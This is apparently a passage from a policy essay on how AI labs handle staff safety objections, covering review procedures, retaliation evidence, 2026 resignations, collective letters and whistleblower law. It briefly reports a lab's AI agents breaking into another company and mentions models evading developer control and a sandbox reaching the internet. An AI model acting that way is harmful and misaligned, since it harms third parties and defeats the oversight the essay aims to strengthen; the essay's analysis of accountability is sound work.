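| Anthropic, report of noncompliance | Whether the company broke its scaling policy | Only if a weak test would break the policy |
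| NRC, differing professional opinion | Whether the agency's position should change | Yes, with written reasons |
| NASA, dissenting opinion | Which side's position to follow | Usually, though a manager may accept the risk instead |
| IETF, rough consensus | Whether the group has answered the objection | Yes, unless the group shows that it doesn't matter |

A "yes" in the last column doesn't guarantee a correct answer. An NRC panel could wrongly conclude that one try was enough, and an IETF chair could accept a poor reply, but the tester could then challenge the stated reason on appeal. Under OpenAI's standard, she may have nothing to challenge, because nobody has claimed that the test was adequate.

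A "no" doesn't make a procedure useless either. Suppose the lab's executives know that the model got only a single try, believe that ten tries would push it over the threshold, and decide to release it with extra monitoring. They would then disagree with the tester only about acceptable risk, and a reviewer would be right to ask who decided and what they knew. The lab should therefore find out which kind of disagreement it has before choosing a reviewer.

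### Why labs prefer ordinary discussion

OpenAI wants staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary meetings where possible, because discussing and resolving them "can be a high context endeavor". To judge the tester's objection, a reviewer has to know how her colleagues built the tasks, how earlier models did on them, and how real attackers work. Her colleagues may already know this, while a compliance officer would need weeks to learn it.

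This is a good reason to start with discussion, as the NRC does. It makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year, and Harrison notes that nobody can count how many disagreements its staff settle in the normal course of work. The tester's dispute doesn't need a panel if colleagues agree to rerun the test.

Ordinary discussion works less well once it has failed to settle a dispute. The people with the most context often designed the test, and they may have spent a month defending it. If a question needs a lot of context, that is a reason to choose expert reviewers, but it doesn't mean the original team should have the last word.

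Independent review takes time that labs often don't have. A lab that releases a model every two months would release about three more before an NRC panel issued its decision. If each of the panel's three members spent half their time on the case for 75 days, the review would take about 112 working days in total, from the same specialists the lab needs to test its next model. Interviewees in Harrison's review broadly agreed that the effort spent on an objection should depend on its importance.

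Secrecy is a harder problem because a panel reviewing the tester's objection may need to see the tasks, the model's successful attacks and perhaps the model itself. Each additional person could leak this material or have it stolen. When Anthropic stopped promising the full Risk Report to all regular-clearance staff, it similarly cited highly sensitive information, along with the company's growth.

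That limits who can serve on a panel, but it rarely makes a panel impossible. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees see the full report, and a panel needs only three people. METR reviewed unredacted material about Opus 4 and still published its disagreements. It also judged that the redactions in the public report were justified, so readers didn't have to rely on the company's word for that. A lab can also vary how much each reviewer sees, since someone can judge whether ten tries would be a fair test without seeing a working attack.

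### A faster review for a lab

A lab could copy the most useful parts of these procedures and finish a review in a week. If the tester and the head of testing still disagree after talking, they write down one question that both accept, such as "Would this model solve at least 20 of the 40 tasks with ten tries at each?" An NRC panel does much the same with its summary of issues. The lab then picks two specialists who didn't work on the assessment and already have access to the model. The tester nominates one of them.

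The specialists have five working days to answer "yes", "no" or "we can't tell", with reasons, and they can rerun the test. An executive still decides what to do about the model, but if she goes against their finding, she must explain why in writing. Harrison lists a similar rule at the FDA as a best practice. The objection, the finding and any explanation go to everyone who must approve the release. Similarly, NRC papers for the commissioners should include any significant differing opinions, so senior people don't have to discover a disagreement themselves.

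Each review would take about ten working days of specialists' time. Six a month would occupy three people full time, which a large lab can afford but a small one may not. To limit the number of reviews, the lab could refuse to hear the same objection twice without significant new information, as the NRC does, and reserve the procedure for objections that could change a decision. Someone other than the head of testing should judge whether an objection qualifies.

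A week may still be too long if the release is on Thursday. The lab then has to choose between delaying the release and going ahead before it has an answer. As before, the choice should depend on how bad the harm could be and whether anyone could undo it.

If the rerun produces 14 successes, the tester will have been wrong about the threshold, and the lab will have taken ten days' work to find out. If it produces 21, the lab will have avoided releasing a dangerous model without the planned restrictions. A result of 19 is harder to judge, because the model might have crossed the threshold with slightly better tools or a few more tries. The specialists might have to answer that they can't tell, and whoever signs off the release should read that answer in the specialists' own words rather than be told that the review found no problem.

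## What happens after an objection is overruled

Suppose the rerun of the hypothetical lab's hacking test ends with 19 successes, one short of the threshold for restrictions, and the specialists can't tell whether better tools would produce another success. The executive in charge releases the model without the restrictions, against the tester's advice. He may be right, but the tester still works there, people are using the model, and new evidence could turn up next week.

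### What the executive owes the tester

The executive should give the engineer a written reason for overruling her, a record of the disagreement that includes her view in her own words, and a statement of what would reopen the decision. This all fits on half a page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision, 4 May | Release without restrictions on hacking. The threshold is 20 tasks out of 40 |
| Objection | "Attackers will have better tools than ours. I expect this model to reach 20 by the end of June" |
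| Specialists' finding | 19 tasks with ten tries each. Can't tell whether better tools would add another |
| Reason for going ahead | We can cut off a suspicious account within an hour, and none of the 19 tasks involved a well-defended network |
| What would reopen the decision | A score of 20 in any later test, or a new public tool that lets a similar model solve two more tasks |
| Who checks | One of the two specialists, every two weeks until 30 June |

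The tester can check the reason and dispute it if she knows that cutting off an account actually takes a day. She couldn't dispute a note saying only that leadership had "weighed all the evidence." Her prediction has a date, so in July the lab can see whether she was right and add the result to its record of past objections.

The hardest entry to write is the one listing the conditions for reopening the decision. "A successful attack on a hospital" would be a useless condition, because it would be met only after the harm. Someone should watch for each condition, but not the head of testing, who spent a month defending the original result. An executive who wants to be left alone could set a condition that will never be met, such as a score of 35, so the tester should propose the conditions. If the executive rejects one, the record should include it with his reason. Whoever approves the next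 version of the model should read the record first.

### Disagree and commit

Many technology companies expect staff to "disagree and commit", which means arguing against a decision before it is made and then helping it succeed. It is one of Amazon's leadership principles. In his 2016 letter to shareholders, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, described how he told a team that he doubted a programme it wanted to make, then approved it anyway.

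The case for the rule is that debate has to end at some point. If the tester's allies reopen the debate about the release at every meeting, nobody has time for the next model. And if the engineers who opposed the release work half-heartedly and are slow to build the account monitoring, the release may go badly for that reason, and nobody will learn whether the decision itself was wrong.

Bezos's example is an easy one, though, because he was the boss deferring to his staff and the worst likely outcome was a dull television programme. In the same letter he recommended making reversible decisions quickly. A lab can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't recall one after releasing its weights, the numbers that make the model work, for anyone to download. The tester should therefore have a chance to take her objection to the board before a release of that kind.

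The rule is also harder to justify when the lab wants the objector to do the work. The lab can reasonably ask the tester not to obstruct the release, and usually to carry on with her ordinary job, as the NRC asks of its dissenters. It should not ask her to sign a statement that the test was adequate, because she believes that is false and readers of the assessment would count her signature as evidence. She could instead sign a statement that she ran the test as described.

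If the engineer can't in good conscience build part of the system, the lab should offer her other work at the same pay and let her choose. Moving her against her wishes may look like a punishment, and may be one. She should also be able to bring new evidence after committing to a decision, because otherwise the conditions for reopening it would mean nothing.

### Whether objectors suffer for it

The most detailed evidence on retaliation against this kind of objector comes from the NRC. In 2013 it surveyed employees who had used its non-concurrence process, a formal way to object to a draft document before managers approve it. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports that three-quarters of the participants said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 25% thought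 managers had passed them over for promotion. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views.

Those alarming percentages may describe very few people. Government Executive doesn't say how many took part, and the figures on harm could come from a group as small as eight, with six, five and two people reporting the three kinds of harm. The 32% figure would need at least 19 answers, so the number of respondents may have varied by question.

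The NRC's enforcement office studied the subject again in a report it circulated in January 2018, which covered the 2013 results and a second survey of people whose cases closed between 2014 and 2016. "Many" of those who had objected believed they had suffered for it. The agency released a public version in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), but blacked out the response rates and the share reporting harm on the grounds that readers might identify people in so small a group. According to the NRC (2014), staff had filed only 28 differing professional opinions, the agency's formal objections to established positions, since 2004.

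David Lochbaum, who wrote about nuclear safety for the Union of Concerned Scientists, obtained an uncensored copy of one page. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), he infers from percentages such as 11% and 22% that nine people who had filed these opinions answered in 2013. Everyone who answered in 2016 reported a negative consequence, but he accepts that this could have been one person.

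The surveys also recorded what objectors believed had happened to them, and such beliefs aren't always accurate. In 2010 the agency's inspector general confirmed that several objectors had received lower scores in their next performance review, but couldn't establish that their objections were the cause.

Larger surveys of the whole agency show how common the fear was. In 2015, 77% of employees thought it was safe to speak up, compared with 45% in 1998. But 20% had heard of someone in the past year who had met a negative reaction after raising a differing view, though one well-known case could account for many of those answers. About 15% would not use the formal procedures, and 82% of them said they feared the consequences, so fear was keeping roughly one employee in eight from using the procedures. In 2017, 69% of about 2,400 respondents believed they could raise concerns without fear of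 negative consequences, and 17% did not.

The NRC concluded that the data didn't show reprisal to be pervasive. Lochbaum replied that the agency defines a "chilling effect" as a perception that managers discourage or punish concerns, and that its own surveys prove staff have that perception. He is right about the definition, though it is so broad that most large employers would probably meet it. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that some objectors believed they had suffered for objecting, and that this belief discouraged others from objecting. It can't show how often retaliation happens.

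There is less evidence about AI workers. AIWI has invited staff at six frontier labs to take an anonymous survey, developed with Coventry University, on what stops them from speaking up. People with bad experiences may be the most likely to respond. AIWI has also published the cases of six named whistleblowers from technology companies. Only one still works at the company where they raised their concerns. Another, Lukasz Krupski, won two legal cases after reporting safety problems at Tesla, received about £10,000, and remains unemployed. AIWI chose these six cases from more than 70, so they don't show what usually happens.

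A lab can learn more from its own personnel records. Suppose 20 engineers filed formal objections last year and six of them got lower ratings at their next review. If one in five of all engineers gets a lower rating each year, about four of the 20 would be expected to get one anyway, and six or more would do so by chance about one time in five. Ten or more would do so by chance only about one time in 400, so chance would then be a very poor explanation. Someone outside the objectors' management chain should make this comparison every year and include promotions, bonuses and transfers. The comparison can't detect informal retaliation, such as colleagues no longer inviting an objector to lunch.

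### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in early January 2026. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination, an allegation she denies. She had earlier opposed a planned mode for adult conversations in ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation.

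The cause of her dismissal is disputed, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. The order of events is consistent with retaliation, but also with the company receiving a complaint about her and believing it. Safety executives raise objections as part of their job, so almost any dismissal of one will come after an objection.

According to the NRC study, an employee has to show that she raised a protected concern, that her employer acted against her, that the people responsible knew about the concern, and that there is reason to think it was part of their motive before the agency investigates further. In Beiermeister's case, the concerns and the dismissal are on record, but the two sides disagree about the motive. It would help to know when the complaint arrived, whether the people who decided on it were the ones she had opposed, and what OpenAI did about similar complaints against people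 who hadn't objected to anything.

Other employees will draw conclusions long before anyone answers those questions. A lab could reduce the damage by having a board member review the dismissal of anyone who has recently made a serious objection. The lab should still be able to dismiss objectors, since some of them will have done something wrong.

### Why some objectors leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). People who feel loyal to an organisation put off leaving and are more likely to speak up first. Managers take complaints more seriously from someone who could leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

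Resignations after an overruled objection can make a lab look healthier than it is. If 20 of its 100 engineers distrust its safety assessments and 10 of those resign, the share who distrust them falls from 20% to 11%, even though the assessments haven't improved.

Several people left AI labs in 2026 and said why. Three of them objected to quite different things.

**Too little deliberation.** Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned after the company agreed to make its models available on the US Defense Department's secure computer systems. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* reports that she accepted that AI has a role in national security, but wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI replied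 that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. This reply defended the limits themselves, but Kalinowski's complaint was that the company had announced the deal before defining them well enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closer to answering her when he acknowledged that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Gizmodo.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two of Anthropic's research leaders publicly backed parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who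 had co-written the internal review of the company's first sabotage report, said Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (ensuring that AI far more capable than people acts as intended). Samuel Marks said that more senior employees are more concerned.

No retest could have satisfied Coxon. He and Anthropic's leaders seem to agree about much of the danger but disagree about whether racing against less careful companies justifies adding to it. Hubinger and Marks apparently share many of his beliefs but stayed, so his beliefs about the danger can't fully explain why he left.

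David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. He left after three and a half years and wrote in The Atlantic that "the time for trial and error is over". He objected to iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge, and argued for precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

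OpenAI's reply is partly fair. The company stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of its own tests, so it doesn't always wait for a failure in public. Some problems also show up only in use, and it is better to find them with a weak model than a strong one. But OpenAI paused its research in August after its agents had broken into another company, which is the pattern Robinson describes. He and OpenAI could test part of their disagreement by counting how many serious problems in those 12 models the company found before release and how many it found afterwards. The count wouldn't settle his main worry, that a single failure of a future model could be too large to learn from.

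According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson also said that he should have stayed and fought to change OpenAI's thinking, but that the company moved too fast for this to be possible. In Hirschman's terms, he left because he had lost faith in voice, and his departure deprived OpenAI of someone who knew how it had justified a dozen launches.

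### When staff object together

Staff can also act as a group, which makes it harder to punish any one of them. On 28 July 2026, employees of several labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*). More than 1,100 people had signed when that article appeared, and Nolan put the number above 1,300 in September.

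The protest was unusual because many of the bosses joined in. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, also names OpenAI's chief research officer and its head of safety, and quotes Anthropic's endorsement.

The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, if that became necessary, and did not ask any company to slow down now. This makes the statement easy for an executive to sign. It also addresses a real problem, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. But the statement doesn't include the objection of an engineer who thinks her own lab's next release is unsafe, and her chief executive can sign it without making any commitment she could hold him to.

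After Coxon resigned, some AI workers urged top executives to pause development. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She asked those staying in their jobs to think about "how to use your leverage in staying", according to The Irish Times. Her approach relies on staff objecting, backed by the possibility that they will quit. A lab can replace one tester, but it would struggle to replace everyone who knows how its tests work. The approach also requires commitments specific enough for staff to show that a company has broken one, and labs have been making theirs vaguer.

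Executives mostly responded warmly. Altman told staff that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. On the Saturday, Amodei published an essay saying "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the effort. Two people told the paper that companies worry that agreeing among themselves to slow down could break antitrust law. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed with Amodei's proposal and called his concerns a "distraction", Tom's Hardware reports. Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train these models and earns more when labs train more, though that doesn't make Huang wrong. He said that if experiments have become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down".

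### Whether the objections changed anything

Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training "partly in response" to the July statement. She may have good grounds, but the article gives no source for this. OpenAI already had another reason to pause, because by 20 July, eight days before the statement, it had linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The attack could also have prompted both the pauses and many of the signatures, without either causing the other.

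The two pauses that Nolan describes were both at companies investigating incidents, so we can't use them to separate these explanations. Looking at companies whose staff signed but whose models hadn't attacked anyone could help separate them. If Google and Meta had paused training in the same weeks without an incident of their own, the statement would look more important.

Coxon's resignation came after the August pauses, so it can't have caused them. It may have affected when Amodei published his essay, which appeared less than a week later. It probably didn't change Amodei's mind, since he had already signed the July statement. The summer's events also didn't stop the companies from building stronger models. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

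There is better evidence that an objection led to a smaller change. OpenAI used to require departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, or lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024, risking about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, and described this publicly. OpenAI dropped the policy after an outcry, according to The Information. The company removed the specific rule he had objected to, and there was no accident that might explain the change instead. AIWI reports that some change at the company followed in all six of its named cases, though people are more likely to remember and write up cases in which something happened. It also concedes that nobody knows how directly Kokotajlo's case influenced later laws.

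Labs could make this question easier to answer by recording what prompted each change to a safeguard. Staff would then know whether objecting had done any good, which many of them doubt.

### What the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company could release a model in a clearly risky way that violates its own safety policy without breaking any law. Employees made the same complaint in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, writing that ordinary protections are insufficient because many of the risks they worry about "are not yet regulated" (VentureBeat).

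California partly closed this gap with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The act protects employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

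The employee can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over her or the power to investigate or correct the problem. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must give monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response to whoever used it, and report to their officers and directors every quarter.

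Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The protection applies from August 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*. The directive covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff. Whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and can go straight to a public authority. An organisation that receives an internal report has seven days to acknowledge it and normally three months to give feedback.

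US senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in 2026 AIWI still described it as proposed. As introduced, the bill would protect people who report a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. LawAI, a research institute, thinks such protections have enough bipartisan support to have some chance of passing.

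### An engineer who thinks a lawful assessment is wrong

Suppose the invented tester wants to tell a regulator that her lab should have restricted the model. The lab followed its published policy and told no lies, but she thinks its judgement was mistaken.

| Law | Does it apply to her? | Does it protect this report? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably, since she assesses risk | Only if she reasonably believes the danger is specific, substantial and catastrophic |
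| EU AI Act and directive | If she is within reach of an EU country's law | Only if she reasonably believes the weak test breaches the AI Act |
| US federal bill | Not yet law | Perhaps, if the danger is substantial and specific |

SB 53 would help her less than it appears. She fears that criminals will use the model to break into computers, but the act counts a cyberattack as catastrophic only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a person directs the model at each step may fall outside the definition, however much damage it does. Her evidence that the model might solve one more task out of 40 also does little to show a specific danger of $1 billion in damage.

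She would have a better case if the lab had broken its published framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow theirs. A framework that promised ten tries at each task would give her a breach to report, but one that promised only "significant effort" probably wouldn't. Vague frameworks therefore weaken staff's legal protection as well as the commitments themselves.

European law may give her more protection. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so she could argue that a badly designed test breaches that duty. Her belief would only have to be reasonable, even if it turned out to be wrong. But if her employer can show that experts disagree about how many tries a test needs, she may struggle to argue that its choice was a breach. If she works in San Francisco, she may not be able to rely on European law.

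The engineer who trains models and waits four days for approval of her sandbox has weaker legal protection in California than the tester. Even if she discovers that the sandbox can reach the internet through its software server, which is more alarming than what the tester found, SB 53 may not cover her because assessing risk isn't her job. She would then depend on general laws that mostly cover reports of lawbreaking.

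A lab can fill these gaps without waiting for legislation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, distinguishes breaches of a company's safety framework from credible safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy. A lab could promise not to retaliate against anyone, in any job, who raises such a concern in good faith with its board or a named regulator. The promise would be weaker than a law because the company could change it, but it would cover both engineers today.

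### What a lab can fairly keep secret

Labs have strong reasons to stop staff from publishing whatever they like. If the tester posted the model's 19 successful attacks to prove her point, criminals could use them. A detailed account of how the lab trained the model could help a competitor, and a description of how it guards the weights could help a thief. Colleagues also need to be able to think aloud in meetings without worrying that their words will end up in a newspaper. An engineer who has seen only part of the evidence could frighten the public over a problem that another team has already fixed.

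These reasons justify limits on what she reveals and to whom, but not complete silence. A regulator who can handle secrets needs to see the attacks, while the public doesn't. Bommasani and colleagues argue that clear reporting procedures can make companies more accountable while protecting trade secrets and security. An engineer with nowhere safe to take her evidence is more likely to take it to a journalist.

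Some restrictions protect a company's reputation rather than its secrets. OpenAI's old ban on criticism by former employees would have covered someone who called the company careless without disclosing anything confidential. The Information reports that an unnamed AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after the group campaigned for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, though such a policy seems unlikely to contain secrets.

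Searching for leakers is harder to judge. AIWI describes a report from February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and documents, and used it to work out which employees could have seen information that reached the press. A company may reasonably want to know who is leaking its security plans. But staff can't tell whether the company would also use the tool to identify whoever complained about a safety test, so some will stop trusting the anonymous channel. The lab should state in writing that its security team is not allowed to try to identify people who use that channel, and have someone outside the team check the tool's logs.

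The confidentiality agreement should say in plain language what an employee may tell a regulator, the board, a lawyer and the public. It might let the tester show the attorney general everything, tell her own lawyer what he needs to advise her, and say publicly that she disagreed with the release, but not how the attacks work.
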